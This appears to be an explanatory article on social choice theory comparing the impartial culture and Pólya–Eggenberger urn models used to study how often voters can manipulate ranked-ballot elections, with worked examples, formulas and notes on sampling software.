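# Impartial Culture and Pólya Urn Models in Experiments on Election Manipulation

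## Voting rules, preference profiles and what counts as manipulation

In a ranked-ballot election, each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst, and a voting rule determines the winner from these rankings. A voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a ranking that differs from their real preferences. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, call this manipulation, or strategic voting. Every reasonable rule for three or more candidates allows it in some elections, so since the 1980s they have studied how often it is possible under each rule and how hard it is for a voter to work out which insincere ballot to cast.

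Answering either question requires many elections, which researchers usually generate at random, most often with one of two models. Impartial culture draws each voter's ranking independently and uniformly from all possible rankings. In the Pólya–Eggenberger urn model, later voters' rankings tend to repeat earlier ones. Results under one model do not always hold under the other. Papers also differ in what they count as manipulation, and a difference in results caused by the measure can easily be mistaken for an effect of the random model.

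### Rankings, profiles and rules

A ranking orders all m candidates with no ties. For example, abc ranks a first, b second and c last. There are m! possible rankings, which is six for three candidates and 120 for five. A profile assigns one ranking to each of n named voters, so there are (m!)ⁿ possible profiles.

Most voting rules ignore who cast which ballot, so their outcome depends only on the voting situation, which is the number of voters who hold each ranking. Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson, in *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, give the example of five voters with ballots abc, abc, bca, cab and bac. With the rankings listed in the order abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba, the voting situation is (2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0). For n voters and m candidates, there are "n + m! − 1 choose n" voting situations, far fewer than the number of profiles. Eight voters and three candidates give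 1,679,616 profiles but only 1,287 voting situations. Some situations cover many more profiles than others. Only one profile fits a situation in which all eight voters agree, while 8!/(2!·2!·3!·1!) = 1,680 profiles fit a situation with groups of 2, 2, 3 and 1. Drawing a profile at random is therefore a different experiment from drawing a voting situation at random.

Three voting rules come up often. Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins. Under Borda's rule with m candidates, a candidate gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, down to 0 for each last place, and the highest total wins. Under single transferable vote (STV, which economists usually call Hare's procedure) with one seat to fill, a candidate with more than half the first places wins. If nobody has more than half, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, each of that candidate's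 ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it, and the count starts again. Irish presidential elections and elections to the Australian House of Representatives use STV, as Walsh (2010) notes in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*.

Plurality and Borda are scoring rules, which give each position on the ballot a fixed weight. Rescaling the weights does not change the winner, so the weights 2, 1, 0 and 1, ½, 0 define the same rule for three candidates. Antiplurality, or veto, is the scoring rule that gives one point to every candidate except the one ranked last. Comparisons also often include Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the best record of wins minus losses in head-to-head majority contests, and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly drops every candidate whose Borda score is below the average.

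### An election with eight voters

*Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* (Pritchard and Wilson, 2009) includes a worked example of a small Borda election with weights 1, ½ and 0. Two voters rank acb, two rank abc, three rank bca and one ranks cab. Candidate a scores 4.5, b scores 4 and c scores 3.5, so a wins.

The winner, a, is the last choice of the three bca voters. They cannot help b, because they already put b at the top and a at the bottom, and nobody else prefers b to a. But they can help c, since each of them who votes cba moves half a point from b to c. If two do it, c ties with a at 4.5. If all three do it, c wins outright with 5 points against 4.5 for a. Pritchard and Wilson add that an outright win requires all three, which is slightly wrong. Two of them and the cab voter could all vote cba, giving c 4.5, a 4 and b 3.5, though three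 is still the smallest number of voters who can make c win outright.

Manipulation in this election helps the candidate who came third. The runner-up cannot be made to win, despite being only half a point behind, so the margin between winner and runner-up does not determine whether anyone can manipulate. No voter can gain by acting alone. If one bca voter switches, c's score rises only to 4. The cab voter can lower a's score by voting cba, but that elects b, whom this voter likes least.

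### From whether to how often

Borda's rule is not unusually fragile. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later proved that the problem is general. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state their theorem as follows. Take any rule that always names a single winner, is defined for three or more candidates and accepts every possible profile. Then at least one of these is true:

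- one fixed voter always gets their first choice, so the rule is a dictatorship;
- some candidate cannot win under any profile;
- in some profile, some voter gains by misreporting their ranking.

Nobody wants a rule of either of the first two kinds, so we are left with rules that can be manipulated. Gibbard's proof uses game theory. He considered games whose payoffs are left unspecified and showed that only trivial ones guarantee every player a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, for all possible payoffs. If nobody could manipulate a voting rule, sincere voting would be a dominant strategy for every voter.

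Conitzer and Walsh discuss ways around the theorem without much enthusiasm. If the candidates can be placed on a line and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite, then voters cannot manipulate a rule that elects the median voter's favourite. But nobody can make real preferences fit this pattern. Choosing the winner by lottery helps only a little, because a later theorem of Gibbard's shows that any manipulation-proof lottery is a mixture of rules in which either one voter's ballot decides the winner or only two candidates can ever win.

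The theorem does not establish how often a rule can be manipulated. In its sense, a rule is manipulable whether voters can manipulate it at one profile out of 1.7 million or at a million of them. The next question is which rule is manipulable least often. Pritchard and Wilson point out that the answer depends on how voters behave and on the measure used. Calculating frequency requires a probability model, which gives every profile a weight. *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation* (Nitzan, 1985) was among the first studies to do this calculation, for Borda, plurality and one other scheme, under impartial culture.

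### Four quantities that share a name

Nitzan asked whether a single voter can gain by voting insincerely. The probability that at least one voter can do so alone is now called the Nitzan–Kelly index, after Nitzan and Jerry Kelly. Ivanov (2023), in *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures for the Case of Large Numbers of Voters*, defines it as the share of all profiles that are manipulable and estimates it by brute force. A program generates a million random profiles, lets each voter in turn try all m! − 1 insincere rankings, and marks the profile as manipulable if any attempt gives that voter a better result. A change that gives the voter a worse result doesn't count, as when a voter whose sincere ranking is bac submits a different one and the winner changes from a to c.

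The same name is also used for a slightly different number. In *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures in Impartial Anonymous Culture*, Aleskerov, Ivanov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2015) divide the number of manipulable voting situations by the total number of voting situations. In the smallest possible case, with two voters, three candidates and Borda's rule, Reyhani and colleagues find that manipulation is possible only when the voters agree on who is last and disagree about the other two. If the votes are abc and bac, for instance, a and b tie, and the bac voter can break the tie by voting bca. This happens in three of the 21 voting situations and six of the 36 profiles, so the index is 1/7 if we count situations and 1/6 if we count profiles.

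A coalition can often succeed where a lone voter fails, as the eight-voter election shows. A second quantity is therefore the probability that some coalition, of any size, can change the result to its members' advantage. To find out whether any coalition can replace a with b, only the coalition of everyone who prefers b to a needs to be tested, because members who are not needed can vote sincerely.

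The probability that some coalition can gain does not distinguish manipulation by two voters from manipulation by two million. Pritchard and Wilson therefore study the size of the smallest coalition that can gain, which is two in their eight-voter election if a tie counts as success. If the random model and the treatment of ties stay the same, the distribution of this size gives both earlier measures. The probability that the size is one is the Nitzan–Kelly index, and the probability that it is finite is the probability that some coalition can gain.

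The size of the smallest manipulating coalition does not show how hard such a coalition is to find. With six cab voters and two bac voters, two manipulators are enough to force a tie under both antiplurality and a scoring rule with weights 3, 2 and 0. Any two of the six cab voters can do this under antiplurality, but the 3, 2, 0 rule requires both bac voters. Reyhani and colleagues calculate that an organiser who interviews voters in random order would find a coalition after about 2.6 interviews on average under antiplurality and after 6 under the 3, 2, 0 rule.

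Computer scientists mostly study a different problem. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) asked whether, given the rankings of all the other voters, a manipulator can cast a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win. In the coalition version, several given manipulators cast ballots. Neither version includes the manipulators' sincere rankings. Conitzer and Walsh concede that the name "manipulation" is open to dispute, since the manipulators might not have to vote strategically.

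The two definitions give different results on a unanimous profile. Suppose ten voters all rank abc and the rule is plurality. Everyone's favourite wins, so no voter or coalition can gain, and the profile adds nothing to the Nitzan–Kelly index. But any one voter can make candidate a win, whatever ballot they cast. If a program picks the target candidate at random, as Walsh did, it will record a success for this profile one time in three. More generally, with m candidates, a voter with no influence scores 1/m on this measure, because a random target is already the winner one time in m. Walsh's probabilities are higher than 1/m, which he attributes to breaking ties in the manipulator's favour.

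Six of the ten voters could together elect c, whom all ten rank last. This counts as a successful manipulation on the chosen-candidate question, even though it leaves every voter worse off. Nearly unanimous profiles are rare under impartial culture and much more common in an urn with strong copying, so the result of comparing the two models can depend on which question the researcher asked.

### What the usual definitions assume

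Nearly all of this work assumes that manipulators know all the other ballots, which Conitzer and Walsh call a rough approximation at best. They also report the usual defence, that a manipulation which is hard to find with complete information will be no easier to find with guesses. That defence applies to computational difficulty but not to the frequency of manipulation. The frequency index measures the share of elections in which an opportunity exists, which is little guide to how many voters would notice it.

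The other voters are also assumed not to change their votes in response. In the eight-voter election, suppose all three bca voters have switched and c leads a by 5 to 4.5. If the two acb voters respond by voting abc, c loses a point and a wins again. Pritchard and Wilson state that their measure leaves out such counter-threats, so a possible manipulation need not be part of any equilibrium of the voting game. Veselova and Karabekyan, in *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, drop both assumptions. Their voters know only the result of an opinion poll, and they manipulate only if doing so might help and could not hurt. When the poll reveals just the winner and voters allow for other manipulators, opportunities to manipulate vanish under every scoring rule once the number of voters passes a threshold that depends on the number of candidates.

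Whether a manipulation succeeds can also depend on how ties are treated. In the eight-voter election, two bca voters can bring c level with a. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, a still wins, so the smallest successful coalition has three members. If a coin toss breaks the tie, c has an even chance of winning, so two are enough. A researcher can also leave ties unbroken and compare sets of winners, but then has to decide how voters rank those sets. For example, a risk-averse voter who ranks abc would prefer b for certain to a tie between a and c, while a risk-loving voter with the same ranking would prefer the tie.

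The treatment of ties matters in small elections. For Hare's procedure with three candidates and 18 voters under impartial culture, Ivanov found an index of 0.12 with risk-loving voters and 0.23 with risk-averse ones. With 9,990 voters, the two figures were 0.00804 and 0.00814. The treatment of ties is therefore the first thing to check when comparing indices from two papers on elections of twenty voters.

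### When a manipulation is hard to compute

A voter may be unable to find a winning insincere ballot even when one exists. With ten candidates there are 3,628,800 possible ballots, and trying them all soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. Bartholdi and colleagues showed that under plurality, Borda and several other rules, a greedy method finds a winning ballot for a single manipulator if there is one. The manipulator puts the chosen candidate first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can be ranked there without overtaking the chosen one. If no candidate fits, no winning ballot exists.

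Suppose a ninth voter joins the Borda election above and wants c to win. Ranking c first gives c 4.5 points. Ranking a second would raise a to 5, above c, so the voter ranks b second, which brings b to 4.5, and a last, which leaves a at 4.5. All three candidates tie, so the ballot cba succeeds if ties are broken in the manipulator's favor, and otherwise no ballot does. This method needed two checks instead of a check of all six complete ballots, and its running time grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election.

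No known method has such a guarantee for STV. The lower places on a ballot matter only after eliminations, and the order of elimination depends on the ballot, so the manipulator cannot fill in the ballot one place at a time. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that the problem is NP-hard for a single voter. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, here by adding the ballot and counting the votes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and no one has found such a method. Conitzer and Walsh report that under Borda's rule the greedy method finds the best ballot for one manipulator, but the problem is NP-hard for two.

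These results concern the worst case. They mean that any fast method will fail on some elections, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, but they don't establish how often such elections occur. They also apply only when the number of candidates can grow without limit. With three candidates, a lone manipulator has six possible ballots under any rule, including STV, and can try them all.

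## Impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely

Impartial culture is the simpler and older of the two random models. Each voter's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly from the m! possible rankings of m candidates, so a program can generate an election by shuffling the list of candidates once per voter. With three candidates, there are six rankings, so one roll of a die can choose each voter's ranking. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) uses an equivalent method that is easier to use in proofs, in which each voter gives every candidate a random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates from the smallest number to the largest.

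Because the draws are independent, every profile has the same probability, (1/m!)ⁿ. Voting situations are not equally likely, because some cover many more profiles than others. With eight voters and three candidates, the situation in which everyone ranks abc has a probability of 1 in 1,679,616, while one in which four particular rankings have 2, 2, 3 and 1 voters has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Impartial anonymous culture, which makes all voting situations equally likely, gives these two the same probability.

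### Guilbaud's count

Researchers usually credit the model to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, a French mathematician who published a paper in 1952 on theories of the general interest. Guilbaud was studying majority cycles, a problem that Condorcet had described in 1785. If three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. There is then no Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head.

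Guilbaud wanted to know how rare such cycles are. With three voters and three candidates, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6%) contain a cycle. The share rises to 7.0% for five voters and 8.4% for 25, and approaches 8.77% as the number of voters grows. Guilbaud gave this limit as 1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3). His only explanation was that the usual methods produce it, which Monjardet calls "rather puzzling" in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*.

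This count of profiles did not rest on a theory of how people vote. Monjardet (2005), in *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*, points out that it is equivalent to giving each ranking a probability of 1/m!. Guilbaud used the result as a benchmark. If real assemblies produced cycles much more often than one time in ten, it would be reasonable to look for a specific cause.

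The name "impartial culture" came later, most likely from Mark Garman and Morton Kamien in 1968. A "culture" is a probability distribution over rankings, from which each voter independently draws one. Garman and Kamien proposed calling a culture "similar" if a large electorate drawn from it has a Condorcet winner more often than under the uniform distribution, and "antagonistic" if less often. By the time Gehrlein reviewed the field in *Condorcet's Paradox* (1983), impartial culture was one of its standard assumptions and several teams had run computer simulations with it.

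### Equally likely rankings are not equally common

The model treats all candidates alike. With m candidates, each has a 1/m chance of taking any given place on a ballot, and a voter is as likely to prefer a to b as b to a. Voters' rankings are also independent, so knowing one voter's ballot doesn't help predict another's. Two voters have the same ranking with probability 1/m!, which is one in six for three candidates and one in 120 for five.

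Some rankings can still be more common than others in a sample. With three candidates and six voters, each of the six rankings appears exactly once in only 720 of the 46,656 possible profiles, or 1.5%. With five candidates and 100 voters, on average about 52 of the 120 possible rankings will not appear.

The number of voters holding each ranking follows a multinomial distribution, like the counts of each face when someone throws a fair die with m! sides n times. Each count has mean n/m! and variance n(1/m!)(1 − 1/m!). For three candidates and 100 voters, the mean is 16.7 and the standard deviation 3.7. For 10,000 voters, the mean is 1,667 and the standard deviation 37. The mean grows a hundredfold but the standard deviation only tenfold, so the groups tend to differ more in absolute numbers but less relative to their size. In this relative sense, the groups in a large electorate are "about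 equally numerous" (Pritchard and Wilson, 2009, *Impartial-culture asymptotics*).

### Why margins are of order √n

Candidates' scores behave in the same way. Under Borda's rule with three candidates and weights 2, 1 and 0, candidate *a* receives 2, 1 or 0 points from each voter with equal probability. The points from one voter have mean 1 and variance 2/3, so *a*'s total over n independent voters has mean n and standard deviation √(2n/3).

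The gap between a's total and b's matters more than either total alone. A single voter changes the gap by +1 (abc or cab), +2 (acb), −1 (bac or cba) or −2 (bca). These six values average zero, and their squares average 12/6 = 2. After n voters, the gap therefore has mean zero and standard deviation √(2n).

To get the margin, we need the gap between the two highest scores, whoever holds them. Pritchard and Wilson use the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent draws are approximately normal, to show that candidate a's score under any scoring rule is close to

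n·w̄ + √n · σ · √(m/(m − 1)) · (Zₐ − Z̄).

Here w̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rule's weights, the Z's are independent standard normal variables (one per candidate), and Z̄ is their average. In the Borda example w̄ = 1, σ² = 2/3 and m/(m − 1) = 3/2, so the factor multiplying √n is 1. The margin is then √n times the gap between the largest and second-largest of three standard normal draws. That gap averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85.

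| Borda's rule, three candidates | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 100 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of one candidate's score | 8.2 | 82 |
| Average margin in points | 8.5 | 85 |
| Average margin as a share of the average score | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| Chance of a tie for first place | 4.1% | 0.42% |

The last two rows show that as n grows, elections get closer relative to the size of the electorate, yet exact ties get rarer. Both happen because the typical margin grows in proportion to √n. This is slower than n, so the margin shrinks as a share of the vote. But because the margin still grows, the probability spreads over more possible whole-number margins, and the probability of a tie falls in proportion to 1/√n.

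The same effect is extreme in head-to-head contests. Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues observe in *Behavioural social choice* that under impartial culture every two candidates are exactly tied in the underlying distribution, but a sample with an odd number of voters can never reproduce that tie. However large such a sample is, a majority will prefer one candidate to the other, and chance alone decides which, so a larger sample does not give a better picture of the population's majority preference, as it usually would.

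Regenwetter and colleagues call such distributions "knife-edge", because a tiny change in them transforms the results. Suppose each voter prefers a to b with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50. Among n voters, a's expected lead over b is then 0.02n, with a standard deviation of about √n. With 100 voters, the lead is 2 and the standard deviation is 10, so the bias hardly shows. With 10,000 voters they are 200 and 100, and with a million they are 20,000 and 1,000, which leaves b no realistic chance of winning. Narrow margins in large electorates therefore depend on assuming that the candidates are exactly balanced, not just that voters are independent.

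### The culture with the most cycles

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved a result for three candidates in the limit as the number of voters goes to infinity. If voters draw independently from a single culture whose own majority preferences are transitive, the probability of a cycle is at most 8.77%, the limit under impartial culture. Transitive here means that if a at least ties with b, and b at least ties with c, then a at least ties with c. The theorem also covers cultures with tied rankings.

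The proof first considers a culture in which some pair of candidates is not tied. A large sample will almost certainly reproduce any clear majority in that culture. Given transitivity, each of the two possible cycles would require the sample to reverse at least one clear majority, so the chance of a cycle goes to zero as the sample grows. Therefore, only cultures in which all three pairs are tied can produce cycles in the limit.

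The second step compares these tied cultures. For a voter with no ties, write +1 or −1 for each of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". If all three signs were the same, the voter's preferences would form a cycle, so the signs must add up to +1 or −1. The three correlations between the signs therefore always sum to −1. In a large sample, the probability of a cycle is 1/4 plus 1/(2π) times the sum of the arcsines of these correlations. The sum of the arcsines is largest when each correlation is −1/3, as it is under impartial culture. The probability is then 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 0.0877, which matches Guilbaud's figure. Letting voters tie some of the candidates can only lower this probability.

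Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for any number of candidates, but consider a rigorous proof intractable. They argue that a culture must be tied on every set of three candidates for all possible cycles to keep a positive probability, and that the theorem then suggests impartial culture within each set. Cycles do become more common under impartial culture as candidates are added. Gehrlein's figures imply that a very large electorate has no Condorcet winner 8.8% of the time with three candidates, 17.5% with four, 25% with five and 45% with nine. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a general formula for these limits and explains why they are very accurate even for moderate odd numbers of voters.

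Both conditions of the theorem matter. For a finite electorate, Tsetlin and colleagues consider a culture in which slightly more than half the voters rank abc and the rest divide equally between cab and bca. With 101 voters, a almost certainly beats b and b almost certainly beats c, but c beats a almost half the time, which produces a cycle. If the electorate grows while the proportions stay fixed, a becomes almost certain to beat c, and the probability of a cycle falls towards zero.

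Without transitivity the result fails. If each voter draws abc, bca or cab with probability one third, then on average two thirds of voters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, so a large electorate almost always has a cycle. Sauermann proved that such rotating cultures give the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner, for any number of candidates and any odd number of voters. With three candidates and three voters, the chance is 77.8%, compared with 94.4% under impartial culture. This disproved Gehrlein's claim that impartial culture gives the lowest chance.

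### A hard test for manipulation?

Pritchard and Wilson accept the criticism that impartial culture is somewhat unrealistic, but they use it because they regard it as a good way to concentrate on elections that voters are likely to be able to manipulate. The model favours no candidate, so only chance separates the scores and a clear winner is unlikely. Manipulation is easier when the margin is narrow or when the winner is not a Condorcet winner, and both conditions are common under impartial culture.

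Under the Borda rule, when a leads b, a voter who ranks cba or bac can close the gap by one point by voting bca. With 10,000 voters, the average margin is 85 points, and about 3,300 voters hold one of these two rankings. A single voter can therefore hardly ever change the result, but there are nearly always more than enough voters to form a coalition that can.

The two features that Pritchard and Wilson rely on also reinforce each other. According to *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018), cycles become far more likely when every head-to-head contest in an impartial-culture election is almost tied. With three candidates, the eight possible combinations of head-to-head winners are then about equally likely, and two of them are cycles.

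Pritchard and Wilson defend the model but caution that the more manipulable elections under some other distribution might not resemble impartial culture. They also find the model least convincing with many candidates, because it assumes that all of them are about equally popular. The first caveat is more serious than its brief mention suggests. The theorem on cycles does not prove that impartial culture is also the worst case for manipulation, because an election without a majority cycle can still be manipulated. The eight-voter Borda election described earlier has no such cycle, but three of its voters can elect c.

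A culture can satisfy the theorem's conditions, produce almost no cycles and still be more open to manipulation than impartial culture. Suppose a quarter of voters rank abc, a quarter rank bac, and the other four rankings share the remaining half equally. Candidates a and b are tied and both clearly beat c, so cycles vanish in large electorates. Under antiplurality, each voter gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last. With 10,000 voters, the expected scores are 7,500 each for a and b and 5,000 for c, and the gap between a and b has a standard deviation of only 71 points. If a wins, the roughly 2,500 bac voters can each take a point from a by ranking a last. A small share of them is usually enough to make b win, and c stays far behind. Some coalition can therefore almost always change the result. Under impartial culture, Pritchard and Wilson find that this is possible in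 only about half of large three-candidate antiplurality elections.

The rotating culture shows the opposite combination, with more cycles and less manipulation. Plurality scores have exactly the same distribution as under impartial culture, because each candidate is still equally likely to be a voter's first choice. Suppose a wins so narrowly that one more vote for the runner-up would change the winner. If b is the runner-up, the only voters who prefer b to a are the bca voters, who already vote for b, so no voter can gain by switching. If c is the runner-up, a bca voter can switch to c and make c win. Under impartial culture, a voter who can manipulate almost always exists in both cases. In a large electorate, a single voter can therefore manipulate plurality only about half as often in the rotating culture as under impartial culture, although nearly every rotating-culture election contains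 a cycle.

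## The Pólya–Eggenberger urn, in which votes copy earlier votes

Voters draw their rankings independently under any culture, impartial or not, but the urn model makes later votes depend on earlier ones. The urn starts with m! balls, one for each possible ranking. The first voter draws a ball at random, adopts the ranking on it, and returns it with *a* extra balls that carry the same ranking. (Here *a* is a number, not a candidate.) The second voter does the same with the enlarged urn, and so on until all n voters have drawn.

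With three candidates and a = 1, the urn starts with six balls. If the first voter draws abc, the urn then holds seven balls, two of them abc. The second voter is therefore twice as likely to draw abc as any other particular ranking.

Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya published the urn model in 1923, in a paper on the statistics of linked events. Berg (1985) applied it to voting in *Paradox of voting under an urn model*, to calculate how often majority preferences form a cycle. Berg described *a* as a homogeneity parameter. Certain values of *a* give models that earlier researchers had treated separately, and Berg showed how *a* relates to existing measures of similarity among voters. Nitzan's study of manipulation under impartial culture appeared in the same volume of *Public Choice* as Berg's paper.

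### The probability of a profile

Suppose three voters draw abc, abc and bca, in that order. The probability is

1/6 × (1 + a)/(6 + a) × 1/(6 + 2a).

If the bca voter draws second instead of third, the probability is

1/6 × 1/(6 + a) × (1 + a)/(6 + 2a).

Two numerators have changed places, but the product is the same. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, explain why this always happens. Before the i-th draw, the urn holds m! + (i − 1)a balls, whatever the earlier voters drew, so the denominators never depend on the order. A ranking that k voters have already drawn has 1 + ka balls, so the numerators for that ranking run through 1, 1 + a, 1 + 2a and so on, whenever its voters happen to draw. If k_r voters hold ranking r, the probability of the profile is therefore

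∏ᵣ [1 · (1 + a) · (1 + 2a) ⋯ (1 + (k_r − 1)a)] / [m! · (m! + a) · (m! + 2a) ⋯ (m! + (n − 1)a)],

where rankings that nobody holds contribute a factor of 1.

Since the order of the votes makes no difference, "copying" describes how a program builds the election, not who influenced whom. The first voter is exactly as likely to agree with the hundredth as with the second, and the finished profile does not distinguish leaders from followers. Voters who read the same newspaper could produce the same correlation. The urn changes only which rankings occur together, so each voter taken alone is still equally likely to hold any of the m! rankings, as under impartial culture.

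The urn correlates votes crudely. It produces groups of voters with identical ballots, but it does not make the remaining voters' ballots similar to those. After one voter has drawn abc, for example, the ranking acb, which differs only in the last two places, is no more likely than the complete reversal cba.

With three voters and three candidates, six profiles are unanimous, one for each ranking. Adding up their probabilities gives the chance that all three voters agree:

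(1 + a)(1 + 2a) / [(6 + a)(6 + 2a)].

The other outcomes follow from the same formula.

| Three voters, three candidates | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 1/36 (2.8%) | 3/28 (10.7%) | 91/216 (42.1%) |
| Exactly two agree | 5/12 (41.7%) | 15/28 (53.6%) | 35/72 (48.6%) |
| All three differ | 5/9 (55.6%) | 5/14 (35.7%) | 5/54 (9.3%) |
| Majority cycle | 1/18 (5.6%) | 1/28 (3.6%) | 1/108 (0.9%) |

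The last row gives the kind of probability Berg wanted. Three voters can produce a cycle only if they hold three different rankings, and at every value of *a*, one in ten elections with three different rankings contains a cycle. In this small case, copying makes cycles rarer only by making elections with three different rankings rarer.

### Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture

If a = 0, every factor in the numerator is 1 and every factor in the denominator is m!, so each profile has probability (1/m!)ⁿ, as under impartial culture.

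If a = 1, the numerator for each ranking is 1 · 2 ⋯ k_r, or k_r!. The probability of a profile is the product of these factorials divided by m!(m! + 1) ⋯ (m! + n − 1). To get the probability of a voting situation, we multiply by the number of profiles that fit it, which is n! divided by the same product of factorials. The factorials cancel and leave

n! / [m!(m! + 1) ⋯ (m! + n − 1)] = 1 / (n + m! − 1 choose n).

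This probability does not depend on how many voters hold each ranking, so all voting situations are equally likely. The urn with a = 1 is therefore impartial anonymous culture (IAC).

Profiles are still far from equally likely. In the earlier eight-voter example, the probability of the single profile in which everyone ranks abc equals the total probability of the 1,680 profiles with groups of 2, 2, 3 and 1.

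IAC is older than its connection with the urn. Stanisław Szufa's doctoral thesis, *Map of Elections* (2024), attributes it to Kuga and Nagatani (1974) and Fishburn and Gehrlein (1978). Gehrlein and Fishburn had already published a paper on Condorcet's paradox and anonymous profiles in 1976. Berg and Lepelley's review of the field's probability models, *Note sur le calcul de la probabilité des paradoxes du vote* (1992), cites that paper.

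### How to sample without filling an urn

An urn for ten candidates needs 3,628,800 balls, and one for twenty needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A program can simulate the draws without storing any balls.

After i voters have drawn, the urn holds its m! original balls and ia added ones. If the next voter draws an original ball, all rankings are equally likely. If the next voter draws an added ball, it is equally likely to be one that any of the i earlier voters put there, because each of them added *a* balls. Writing *b* for a/m!, the chance of drawing an added ball is ia/(m! + ia) = ib/(1 + ib). The program therefore works as follows:

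1. Shuffle the candidates to produce the first voter's ranking.
2. For voter i + 1, choose "copy" with probability ib/(1 + ib). If the choice is "copy", pick one of the i earlier voters at random and repeat that voter's ranking.
3. Otherwise, shuffle the candidates again.

With b = 1, the second voter copies with probability 1/2, the third with probability 2/3 and the hundredth with probability 99/100. In an election with 100 voters, an average of only about five get a fresh shuffle. The method also works when *a* is not a whole number, which would be impossible with a physical urn.

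The software library mapof contains a short version of this algorithm. It keeps a number that starts at 1 and grows by *b* after each vote, then picks a random point between 0 and that number. If the point is at most 1, the program shuffles the candidates. Otherwise, it copies a random earlier vote. After i votes, the chance of a shuffle is 1/(1 + ib), as the model requires.

Another library, prefsampling, has a mistake in its *Urn Models* documentation, which gives the probability of a fresh ranking as 1/(urn_size + 1) and the probability of a copy as 1/urn_size. The formula for a fresh ranking is right if urn_size counts only the added balls, in units of m!, so that it equals ib. But the probability of a copy should then be urn_size/(urn_size + 1). As written, the two probabilities do not add up to one, and with b = 0.5 the second voter would copy the first with probability 2.

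The mistake appears to be only in the documentation. The source code of prefsampling includes a function that calculates the exact probability of each voting situation, and its calculation agrees with the formula above. The developers also test simulated frequencies against these probabilities, including for b = 1/24, where elections with four candidates should follow IAC. Researchers who call the library should therefore be unaffected, but anyone who writes a new sampler from the documentation would have to correct the copying probability.

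### Why the number of extra copies is not enough

McCabe-Dansted and Slinko introduced *b* as their main parameter in *Exploratory Analysis of Similarities Between Common Social Choice Rules*, where they measured how often 26 voting rules choose the same winner. They wanted a given parameter value to represent the same level of homogeneity for any number of candidates. A fixed *a* cannot do that, because one extra ball makes a big difference to an urn of six balls (three candidates) and almost none to an urn of 3.6 million (ten candidates).

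IAC therefore corresponds to b = 1/6 with three candidates but b = 1/120 with five. We can measure the effect of this difference by the average number of voters who copy, which is the sum of ib/(1 + ib) over the electorate.

| Candidates | b when a = 1 (IAC) | Average copied votes out of 100 | b when a = 10 | Average copied votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 82 | 1.67 | 96 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 27 | 0.083 | 73 |
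| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.01 |

With three candidates, IAC produces strongly correlated votes. With ten, only about one election in 730 contains any copied votes, so IAC is practically the same as impartial culture. A researcher who adds candidates under IAC also changes the correlation between voters, and so cannot attribute the result to the number of candidates alone. In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) mostly study elections with 100 candidates, where they consider the two models nearly the same and use only impartial culture.

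McCabe-Dansted and Slinko explain their scale by noting that with b = 1 the second voter has a 50% chance of copying the first. This is correct if "copying" means drawing an added ball, but the two voters agree slightly more often than that, because a voter who draws an original ball may get the same ranking by chance. With three candidates, the probability of agreement is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12, or 58%. With five candidates it is 50.4%, so the difference is already negligible.

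Their experiment shows that copying affects comparisons between rules. They generated 10,000 profiles with 85 voters and five candidates at each of several values of *b*, and grouped rules that tended to choose the same winner. Five new groups formed as *b* rose from 0 to 0.2, and three more by 1/3. They found no statistically significant changes between *b* = 1 and *b* = 3. Much of the urn's effect on this comparison therefore appears at low values of *b*.

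The Coombs and exhaustive procedures both repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the most last places, but Coombs stops once a candidate has more than half the first places. Under impartial culture the two procedures chose the same winner in all 10,000 elections, because such early majorities are rare. At b = 1 early majorities are common, and the two procedures no longer fell into the same group. A researcher who had used only impartial culture might have concluded that they were interchangeable.

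High values of *b* can also make elections trivial. Lackner and Lackner show that when b = 1, the chance that all n voters agree is at least 1/n for any number of candidates, so with 100 voters at least one election in a hundred is unanimous on average. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013), a study of algorithms for electing committees, uses b = 0.05 because its authors thought the much higher values in earlier work made votes too strongly correlated. Even at b = 0.05, the hundredth voter copies an earlier one 83% of the time.

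### One letter, two meanings

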